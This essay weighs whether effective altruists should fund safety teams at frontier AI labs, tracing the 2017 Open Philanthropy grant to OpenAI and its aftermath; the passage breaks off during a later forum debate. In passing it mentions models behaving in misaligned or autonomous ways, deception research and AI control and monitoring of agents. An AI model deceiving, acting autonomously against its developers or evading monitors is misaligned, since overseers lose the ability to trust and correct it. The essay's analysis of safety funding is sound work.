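# Should effective altruists fund the safety teams of frontier AI labs?

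## What would it mean to fund a lab's safety team, and when is a cause a priority?

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around 2010 and at first focused mostly on global health charities. Many of its donors have since moved part of their giving to artificial intelligence because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within their lifetimes. The largest effective altruist funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

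The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ people to make those systems safe. A worried donor could pay for more of that work. Effective altruists disagree about whether this is a good use of the money.

### The labs, their safety teams and the risk

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. "General" means that one model can write software, answer a medical question and carry out a long task on a computer. The three labs considered here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). People in the field use "capabilities" both for what AI systems can do and for the work of making them able to do more.

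Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a model to help design a pathogen. It could also happen through misalignment, where a model pursues ends its developers never intended, if nobody manages to stop it. Milder forms of misalignment now appear in securities filings. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) notes that the first risk Anthropic lists for investors is that its models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again.

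A frontier lab's safety team works to find, measure and reduce dangers from the lab's models. Some staff train models to refuse dangerous requests, and others try to provoke bad behaviour before a release so that the company can fix it. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it acts as it does. Safety work is hard to separate from commercial work, since a model that reliably does what its users mean is safer and also sells better. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because it has both a public benefit and a for-profit value. A donor to such a team would be paying for work that the company already has some commercial reason to fund.

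### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes on three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives, compared with its size. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. The three fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

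The three factors are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the quantity a donor cares about. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars increases a $10 million budget by 10% but a $10 billion budget by only 0.01%. If a 10% increase buys about the same progress in either field, the donor's million does about a thousand times more in the smaller field.

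That "if" can be challenged. A field can be small because nothing in it works, and a very young field may need some minimum of people and equipment before it makes progress. Neglectedness is best read as a rule of thumb for diminishing returns. Funders tend to pay for the best projects first, so the more money a field has, the weaker its next project is likely to be.

This is also why effective altruists judge a donation by what an additional dollar would do, rather than by what the average dollar has done. Suppose a charity has saved many lives by distributing ten million mosquito nets, and has already raised the money for every net it can deliver this year. Another dollar would sit in a bank account. Similarly, a safety team with an excellent research record might still be a poor place to give. A gift should be judged by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with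 the gift and what would have happened without it.

A problem and a particular way of working on it can also score differently on the criteria. Someone can believe that catastrophic risk from AI is large and neglected, but that a rich company's safety team is among the least neglected places to work on it. So a donor already convinced that AI risk is a priority still has to assess the labs separately.

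### How the money could get there

Philanthropic money can reach a lab's safety work by at least five routes.

- General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes one such grant, of $30 million over three years, for which the funder took no equity.
- A restricted grant is for a named purpose, such as salaries for a particular research group. The restriction binds the donor's dollars but not the lab's own. If the lab had planned to pay those salaries anyway, it can accept the grant and spend the freed money elsewhere. Displacement is the part of a gift that is cancelled in this way.
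- An equity investment buys a share of the company. The investor may get the money back with a profit, which could then go to other causes, and sometimes gets votes as well. The company can usually spend the proceeds as freely as general support.
- Paid-for training of future staff sends no money to the lab at all. A donor pays for a programme whose graduates may later join a safety team. Among Open Philanthropy's other grants is one of $709,567 to extend MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors.
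- Grants to outside groups pay for people who work with a lab, or on the same problems, without being on its payroll. Some are academics: Open Philanthropy also recommended about $2.6 million over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt's group at UC Berkeley could buy computing power for safety research. Others are outside evaluators, organisations independent of the labs that test their models or review their safety claims, such as METR.

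Training programmes and outside groups are usually charities or university departments, so a donor can fund them whatever the lab's legal form. An evaluator needs the lab's cooperation to see an unreleased model, but can negotiate for that access.

The lab's legal form matters a good deal for the other routes. A company may accept a gift, but the donor gets no charitable tax deduction under US law. A US private foundation can make a grant to a for-profit company only for a charitable purpose. The foundation has to monitor the spending, and the company has to keep the money in a separate fund. In practice, this means the foundation can make a restricted grant but can't give general support. It may also buy shares as a "program-related investment" if its main aim is charitable, not financial.

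### What each lab's legal form allows

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its two main bodies have been OpenAI Group, a business, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

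The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock rather than from that 26%, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a critical piece co-written with Orson Aguilar. The Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board.

A donor can give to the Foundation as to any other US charity, but the money would not go to the safety team by default. The company employs the researchers, and the Foundation's published plans focus on work outside the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), announced at least $1 billion of spending over the following year on disease research, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing of models and basic safety research. The Foundation also does not look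 short of assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that put its OpenAI holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, though nearly all of that is stock and rights to stock, not cash.

That leaves a restricted grant to OpenAI Group itself, or equity. Small donors cannot yet buy OpenAI shares on an exchange, because the company has put off its stock market listing until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Until then, equity is mostly open to large investors who can join a private funding round.

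Google DeepMind gives outsiders the fewest ways to fund its safety work. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain research group in 2023. DeepMind is now a unit of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed corporation with no public benefit clause and no charity in control. DeepMind sells no shares of its own to the public. Anyone can buy Alphabet stock, but that is a stake in search advertising, cloud computing and YouTube as much as in AI research, and the money goes to whoever sold the shares. A donor who wanted to fund DeepMind's safety work directly would have to negotiate a restricted grant with one of the richest companies in the world.

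Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, with no parent charity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* gives its stated purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, but as Vonk rightly points out, this requirement doesn't specify what they must decide. The company's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described its public stock offering as the largest ever.

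Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of Anthropic, but ownership gives a donor very little. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company make up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. The founders elect the other three through a company of their own, which also holds 50.1% of all votes. According to Vonk's account of the prospectus, ordinary shareholders generally cannot change the result of a vote. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, so it received nearly everything those buyers paid. Someone who buys shares now pays another investor, which puts no money into the company.

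Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is a wholly owned company, not a charity, and its purpose is to give away Anthropic's own wealth, for example to nonprofits. A donor who wanted to support the safety team would still have to make a restricted grant to a for-profit business.

In 2017, a philanthropist could write a cheque to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. For all three labs, the direct route now open to most donors is a restricted grant, which is also the route most obviously at risk of replacing money the lab would have spent on safety anyway.

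### The test

Whether a gift helps depends on more than displacement. Safety research can make models more capable, which brings dangerous systems closer. This progress is called capability spillover. Safety research can also lead to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because safety measures have made each risky step less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a lab with stronger safeguards might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

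In words, the net effect of a gift is the safety work it adds after displacement, times the risk that this work removes, minus the harm from capability spillover, minus the harm from risk compensation. As a formula:

N = G × (1 − d) × r − K − C

G is the amount of safety work, say in researcher-years, that the gift would pay for if the lab changed nothing else. The displaced share, d, runs from 0, if the lab cuts none of its own spending, to 1, if it cuts a dollar for every dollar it receives. Each added unit of safety work reduces catastrophic risk by r. K is the harm from capability spillover and C is the harm from risk compensation, both in the same units of risk.

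K and C depend mostly on how much safety work the gift adds. Research that would have happened anyway causes no extra spillover, and a lab has little reason to take more risks because of safeguards it would have had anyway. Displacement therefore mainly shrinks the gift's effect, good or bad. Whether the gift helps or harms depends on whether each added piece of safety work removes more risk than it creates. Two people can agree that a gift to a lab is a bad idea, one because d is close to 1 and the other because K and C are large, and evidence that changes the first person's mind may not change the second's.

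There are two exceptions. First, a well-publicised gift might lead a lab to take more risk by making it look safer, even if the gift added no research. Second, the lab spends the displaced money on something else, quite possibly on capabilities. A fully displaced gift is therefore a contribution to the company's general budget, and it is worth nothing only if the rest of that budget is harmless.

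A positive N is not enough to make the gift a priority. Money that goes to a lab cannot also go to an outside evaluator, a university group or a malaria charity. If B is the good that the same sum would do in its best other use, the condition is:

N > B

To compare funding a safety team with another use of the money, a donor has to measure both in the same units. That is fairly easy when the alternative also aims to reduce AI risk. When the alternative is mosquito nets, the donor also has to decide how many lives saved now a small reduction in the chance of human extinction is worth, and effective altruists have never agreed on that.

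## Why give to the labs that are closest to building dangerous systems?

The main argument for funding a lab's safety team is an argument from proximity. If dangerous AI comes, it will probably come out of a frontier lab, so a safety researcher who works there may be able to do more about it than one who works elsewhere. This is a reason to think that r, the risk that each added unit of safety work removes, is unusually high inside a lab. The argument has four premises:

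- Safety staff inside a lab can study unreleased models with the lab's computing power.
- Their methods can go straight into products.
- They can argue for caution before the company makes a decision.
- If powerful AI comes soon, a few companies will matter more than anyone else.

### Studying models before release

Some experiments need access that only a lab can give. For example, a researcher who suspects that a new training method makes models deceptive will want to compare a model before and after that training, but outsiders usually get only the finished model.

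Shlegeris and Woodruff (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, estimated the value of one part of this advantage, the information. Both write for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on stopping misaligned AI systems from doing harm. Shlegeris asked how many months early he would have to learn everything he would otherwise learn from outside for it to help him as much as the information from a job at a frontier lab. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the lab employees he asked tended to agree. He thought the most valuable inside information was about how labs train their models to behave well, what goes wrong and how staff fix it.

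That advantage is smaller than one might expect, but a less connected outsider would gain more than Shlegeris, who already talks to lab researchers all the time. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of using unreleased models in experiments. The gap can also grow. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Shlegeris and Woodruff thought in May 2026 that competition had since shortened such delays, but that a lab with a big lead could still keep its best models to itself. If AI was speeding up research by then, a two-month delay would also leave outsiders much further behind than it does now.

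A donor can buy computing power for an outside group, but not this access. The safety team already has that access, and a gift could add more people and experiments to make use of it.

### From research into products

A lab's own staff can build a better safeguard into the next release, whereas an outside group that finds one has to publish it and hope that a lab adopts it. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help.

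Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In the interview, he argues that a frontier company can reduce risk well beyond its own products. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can use its reputation for responsibility to recruit, which pushes competitors to improve their practices. It can also tell the world what the most advanced models can do. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company, as the interview discloses.

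These benefits come mostly from having a responsible company at the frontier. Someone could therefore accept everything Karnofsky says about Anthropic and still doubt that its safety team would do much more with another $10 million.

### Arguing for caution early

Outsiders often first hear about a model when the company announces it. Employees can object earlier, while the company is still deciding whether to train the model, use it internally or sell it.

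Influence of this kind was central to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a board seat. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought leading labs would be essential for creating a place where people could do safety research well, especially if companies became more important than universities. It also expected close involvement with a lab to make work on AI risk look more legitimate to other researchers, and the lab to help shape policy discussions if powerful AI seemed near.

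Two of these reasons are weaker now. All three labs have safety teams, so safety research already has a place there. It also has much more legitimacy than it did. Karnofsky (2016) complained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers had little incentive to engage with the risks. Berger and Oehlsen (2025) reported in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all called reducing catastrophic risk from AI a global priority.

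A voice in policy is still worth having. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, lists things a frontier lab is unusually well placed to do, such as sharing demonstrations of alarming model behaviour, supporting the right regulations and pauses, and switching to large amounts of automated safety research at the right time. Some of these would help slow AI development, so people can work inside a lab and still support restraint. But Carlsmith is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing such things when they would significantly hurt its commercial success. This is a serious limitation, because those are the cases where caution matters most. A donor who makes a restricted grant also has less of a voice than Open Philanthropy had in 2017, unless the grant comes with a say in the lab's decisions.

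### If powerful AI comes soon

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at at least 10%. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A year later, Open Philanthropy reasoned that if this happened, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk.

A donor can accept this reasoning without thinking that AI will probably come soon. Suppose a gift to a lab would do 10 units of good if transformative AI comes soon and 1 unit if it comes late, while the same gift to a university group would do 2 units and 3 units. If p is the chance that AI comes soon, the expected values are:

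lab: 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

university group: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

With these invented numbers, the lab is the better choice once p is above 20%.

This premise has held up best. In 2017, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its description of a leading lab, and both are still at the frontier. Forecasters also now expect artificial general intelligence sooner. Berger and Oehlsen note that in 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033.

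Investors, however, have noticed the same thing. According to Berger and Oehlsen, spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure. The calculation above assumes that the gift buys extra safety work no matter when AI arrives. But the faster AI advances, the more money the leading labs can raise, and the less likely their safety teams are to need donations.

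### Making safety cheaper, or getting labs to pay more for it

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Shlegeris, 2026) describes a simple way to think about how extra safety work could change what a lab does. A developer wants its AI to be useful, but most safety measures make it slower, more expensive or less capable. The developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. Shlegeris calls this amount its "safety budget", which covers lost speed and capability as well as money. Someone who wants more safety can therefore develop measures that reduce usefulness less, or get the developer to give up more.

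Suppose a lab will accept a 10% slowdown. Monitoring everything its AI agents do would slow it by 4% and cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Human review of sensitive actions would slow it by 6% and cut the risk by another 2 points. Extra testing would slow it by 3% and cut the risk by half a point. The lab can adopt monitoring and review, but adding testing would exceed its limit. If researchers halve the slowdown from human review, the lab can adopt all three. Without that improvement, it can still adopt all three if its staff persuade it to accept a 13% slowdown.

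A safety team might invent a cheaper form of review or find evidence that makes the lab's leaders more worried. How much a donor should expect from this depends on what kind of developer the lab is.

In what Shlegeris calls the "rushed reasonable developer" case, the developer shares all of your beliefs and values but feels forced to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and would be disastrous if it took the lead. The developer will adopt whichever measures remove the most risk for the resources they require, so if a measure comes to require fewer resources, it will be used right away. Displacement would hardly matter, since the developer would spend any freed money much as the donor would have. Even capability research can help, because a developer in a more comfortable position can sacrifice more for safety. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker in practice than in theory,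 because advances soon spread to other companies.

The other case is "limited political will", where the developer cares less than you do about the risks, or doesn't believe in them, but you have some influence over it. If it shares your values and only disagrees about the facts, good evidence may persuade it. Otherwise, someone has to bargain with it. Valuable employees could threaten to quit unless the company makes safety concessions up to some total cost. If those employees are competent and choose the concessions themselves, they will pick the ones that remove the most risk for that cost. Making safety measures cheaper therefore still helps, but a donation doesn't strengthen anyone's bargaining position at the company. The developer also has good reason to spend the money a donation frees up on its own priorities.

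Both cases assume that whoever pushes for safety has a good idea of what is safe. But the pressure often comes from regulators, the public or employees who haven't thought much about the subject. The developer then has a reason to do the least that will satisfy them. It may adopt a poor safeguard that is easy to explain and check over a good one that nobody outside has heard of.

A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would fix this in principle, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to get below the cap. But Shlegeris thinks companies will be running risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which would look insane to any regulator who believed the figure. He therefore expects such a law to fail because official risk assessments will be wrong, not because governments will set the cap too high.

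Shlegeris expects labs to face both sorts of pressure, and thinks pressure from third parties is plausibly more important. If so, a donor can't assume that a lab will use a technique just because its safety team has made it good and cheap. The donor also has to ask who wants the technique used, and whether those people could tell if the lab had implemented it badly. Shlegeris has favoured AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, partly because outsiders can test control measures more reliably than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

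### Ten people on the inside

The case for helping an internal team may look strongest at a careless company. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a lab that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. Those employees can gather evidence of the danger, install safeguards and try to train a model that people could reasonably trust.

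But they have very little power. Shlegeris imagines them with about 3% of the company's computing power, and anything they introduce has to cause colleagues little inconvenience, or the company will remove it. He still thinks that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, and that every major developer should have some. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a range of scenarios that starts with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. Plan D, at the pessimistic end, is similar to Shlegeris's scenario, with only a small internal team that has limited computing power and little support from the company.

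Readers of Shlegeris's post disagreed about how much such a team could do. One commenter argued from experience at Google that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. He estimated that the team would probably get about 0.3% of the computing power, but thought it could still do useful research. Others pointed out that the company might shut the team out of risky projects or stop hiring people like its members.

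The ten people lack permission more than anything else, so funding them may help less than a donor would expect for such a neglected team. A careless company might accept a grant for their salaries and still refuse to let them monitor its most important systems. Money for computing power could help more, if the company let the team use the machines. Shlegeris also recommends that people outside the company do research that the ten can use, which is an argument for funding outside groups at least as much as for funding the lab.

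By June 2026, Shlegeris had become "less into this theory of change" and more interested in getting companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He still thought it reasonably likely that a few insiders, using techniques that require little sacrifice from the companies, would be an important source of risk reduction. But he worried that taking the companies' point of view had led him to think too much about what people can do with little influence and too little about how to cause major changes. His change of mind gives donors a reason to be less excited about small internal teams, but not to dismiss them.

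### Does the work need a donor's money?

Suppose that all four premises are true. They show that safety work inside a lab matters, but not that it lacks money.

Defenders of giving to labs can reply that a lab won't pay for enough safety work on its own, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Berger and Oehlsen agree that commercial incentives to invest in AI safety are comparatively weak. But a lab that undervalues safety would also be tempted to cut its own safety spending when it receives a gift. Whether a gift would help also depends on whether the work is held back by a lack of money, a shortage of researchers, or the company's unwillingness to slow down. Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe shortage of talent in the field.

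Coefficient Giving, which made the case for proximity in 2017, now mostly points donors elsewhere. Its article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives about ten examples of successful grants, to groups such as Redwood Research, Epoch AI (which publishes data on AI progress) and the training programme MATS, and none went to a frontier lab. A fundraising article isn't a full account of the funder's views, but this one was meant to identify places where extra money would go far, and it didn't suggest the labs' own teams.

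Giving to a lab that is close to building dangerous systems may do more harm as well as more good. If the lab can put its safety team's discoveries straight into products, it can do the same with any discovery that happens to make models more capable.

Only evidence can settle the rest of the case. Funders need to know how much of the work the lab would have funded anyway, and whether safety staff change what the company does even when this costs it money. They also need to know whether capability spillover and risk compensation cancel out the gain, and whether an outside group could do more with the same sum.

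## What happened when effective altruists put money into labs?

Most of the argument over gifts to labs stems from one grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, $10 million a year for three years. People close to effective altruism have also bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, with quite different results.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

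OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time. The funder took no equity, but it sought influence over the whole organisation rather than funding safety work specifically.

Karnofsky and one other director were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to push for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend), careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the partnership was its main reason for giving it.

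The grant was very large for the field. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, the funder recommended about $40 million of grants on AI risk in 2017, including $30 million for OpenAI. Three grants for technical safety research, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and to groups at Berkeley and Stanford, totaled $6.5 million.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised by the size of its grant to OpenAI, and gave several reasons for it. One was that it would accept a small chance of success if the success would be very large. Another was that OpenAI had plenty of other funders. Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing too much of an organisation's budget, because the recipient can end up answering to nobody else. That worry is sensible, but a donor whom the recipient can easily do without has little leverage after it has paid.

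Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs, a judgement that turned out to be right. Friendship could more easily have biased its judgement that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with the funder. The two organisations had earlier disagreed about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

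It set itself three questions to follow up:

- Had the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changed the funder's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did the funder and OpenAI's leaders agree on the key issues about AI risk?

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing its grant to OpenAI. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

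### How the grant did on those questions

On the second question, Open Philanthropy bet correctly. OpenAI remained a leading lab, and after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was probably the best-known AI company in the world.

Agreement with OpenAI's leaders held up much less well. In 2019, two years into the grant, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Around the start of 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Christiano also left, to start a research nonprofit. The funder's strongest connections to OpenAI had been through people who had now left, some of whom were running a competitor.

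Karnofsky then left the board as well, citing a conflict of interest from his wife's role at Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later in 2021. The grant's published terms included no right to name a successor, and its three years of payments had ended. It is therefore unclear how much credit or blame the grant deserves for what Toner did next.

On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director with ties to effective altruism, lost their seats.

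The change of structure in 2019 helps to explain why the board lost. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Loui points out that the nonprofit's original employees had moved into the for-profit. They had a financial interest in its success, so it isn't surprising that they wanted Altman back. Hardly anyone was left at the nonprofit to stand up for it. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they needed the company to keep working afterwards.

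Altman's return to OpenAI counts against the theory behind the grant, though perhaps less than it first seems. For a few days it was quite plausible that he would stay out, and if he had, people might now call the board seat the best purchase in the history of philanthropy. Anyone judging the 2017 decision fairly has to give that possibility some weight, but also has to consider whether removing Altman would have made OpenAI safer, since he could have taken most of the staff to Microsoft and continued there with less oversight.

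The public evidence is thinnest on the first question, whether the grant made a concrete difference. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed. He said that, at a high level, Karnofsky kept room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. That sounds worthwhile, but it doesn't identify a decision that OpenAI would otherwise have made differently. The other half of the question is whether the partnership changed the funder's thinking, and nearly any grant would do that.

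### The review that never appeared

Open Philanthropy is best placed to answer this question, but it doesn't seem to have published its assessment. By early 2018 it had finished an internal review of its AI grants, covering their impact and the lessons learned, and Karnofsky wrote that it might publish a summary later. A year later, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* described internal reviews of two other programmes, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but mentioned no public summary of either. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* listed its AI highlights as continued support for MIRI and for Ought, another research nonprofit, and a second class of AI fellows.

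*Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* (Magnuson, 2022) reports finding no such review on Open Philanthropy's website or the forum, and no later grant to OpenAI in the funder's database. Magnuson inferred that Open Philanthropy had not found OpenAI to be a significant positive force, but admitted that this was speculation.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI no longer needed the grant. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who replied to Magnuson, noted that OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019 and had much better sources of money by then. Even a funder delighted with the partnership would have had little reason to give another $30 million to a company backed by Microsoft. So we can infer very little from the failure to renew about whether the grant worked.

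The missing review matters more than it might for an ordinary grant. Outsiders can't check what a board member learns, and the member may have a legal duty to keep it confidential. Moskovitz said that, for legal reasons, he was unsure what he could share publicly. Donors who try to buy this kind of influence will probably have trouble proving that they got it.

### What would OpenAI have done without the money?

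Moskovitz thinks many critics wrongly assume that the grant helped OpenAI come into existence. He puts the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%". He reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky. His best guess is that without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also mentions that the first donors might have given more.

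That last figure must be about right, since OpenAI had already been running for over a year. But it doesn't address the stronger criticism that worries most people, that the money sped OpenAI up. Moskovitz is "quite skeptical" of this too, and hopes that taking part slowed things down. He may be right, though he is judging a grant made with his own money. If the grant delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors by a few months, it could have delayed much else.

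The sums involved make the sceptical view less certain. Open Philanthropy gave $10 million a year, nearly a third of the roughly $32 million that OpenAI spent in 2017. The whole $30 million grant was almost a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that the nonprofit collected over its history, although OpenAI had announced pledges of $1 billion. Research on large neural networks is also unpredictable, so a lab that can afford one more expensive experiment has one more chance of getting the result that impresses the next investor.

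If other donors would have given the money instead, the funding almost entirely replaced theirs and did little good or harm itself. Any larger effect would then have come from the board seat and whatever value the funder's name had to OpenAI.

### The price of an endorsement

The blogger Ben Hoffman was worried about both OpenAI and the endorsement within weeks of the announcement. His post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI made a race with DeepMind more likely. A lab that thinks it may be about to do something dangerous can stop and check its work only if it has a comfortable lead over its competitors. Since OpenAI published its results, it would also help others who might care less about safety.

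Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab's research was leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that case, his complaint was that OpenAI would draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from organisations working directly on making superintelligence safe.

Hoffman's readers pointed out that Google Brain and the research labs at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI, so this was never a race between two parties. Andrew Schreiber argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to set off a race, because it had humiliated the best players in countries where Go matters a great deal. In 2017 these replies were probably stronger than Hoffman's argument. His fear has looked much more reasonable since ChatGPT came out and competitors hurried to release their own chatbots. But showing that OpenAI was harmful doesn't show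 that the grant was, if OpenAI would have existed without it.

In his second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) disagreed with people who thought the $30 million grant was a bargain for a board seat because it was only 3% of what OpenAI's backers had pledged. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the public support of a major funder of AI safety. In the comments, he added that either the donation materially scaled up OpenAI, which he thought would increase the risk, or its main effect was to lend OpenAI approval.

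One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, because it had famous founders and was hiring all the talent it wanted. Another suggested that OpenAI might have much less cash than its pledges implied, and that the grant could be a trial that would continue if it went well. Hoffman replied that he was thinking about people who would arrive a year later, see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, hear no public criticism from the other grantees, and take this for a consensus.

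Moskovitz's recollection supports half of this. He says Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would have been fine with a refusal. Altman didn't press for the money or offer the seat in exchange for it, by this account, which suggests that OpenAI valued the association. But the spending figures show that the commenter who suspected cash was short was also right. OpenAI seems to have got useful money and a useful endorsement, and both count against the grant for anyone who thinks a stronger OpenAI was a bad thing.

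### Karnofsky's defence

In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the matter "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

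His overall verdict is garbled in the published transcript. The sentence starts by denying that the grant was among the funder's better ones and ends with "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was one of the better ones, or that it was neither better nor worse than most. Just before this, he disagreed with the suggestion that the grant was net negative, adding "but I don't know". It would be unwise to quote him as calling the grant a triumph or a mistake.

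This defence relies heavily on the assumption that another company would otherwise have built something like ChatGPT at about the same time, with less concern for safety. That is possible, and Facebook's leaders were certainly less worried about catastrophe. But Karnofsky gave the interview ten months before Altman's dismissal and return, which was the biggest test of the partnership he was defending.

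### Best grant, or a faster race?

A few months later, Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, asked forum readers what would have happened if safety-minded funders had not supported the labs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, judged by counterfactual positive impact. He thought the board seat had made it notably easier to influence OpenAI, and that this influence had led to a greater emphasis on alignment at a low dollar cost.

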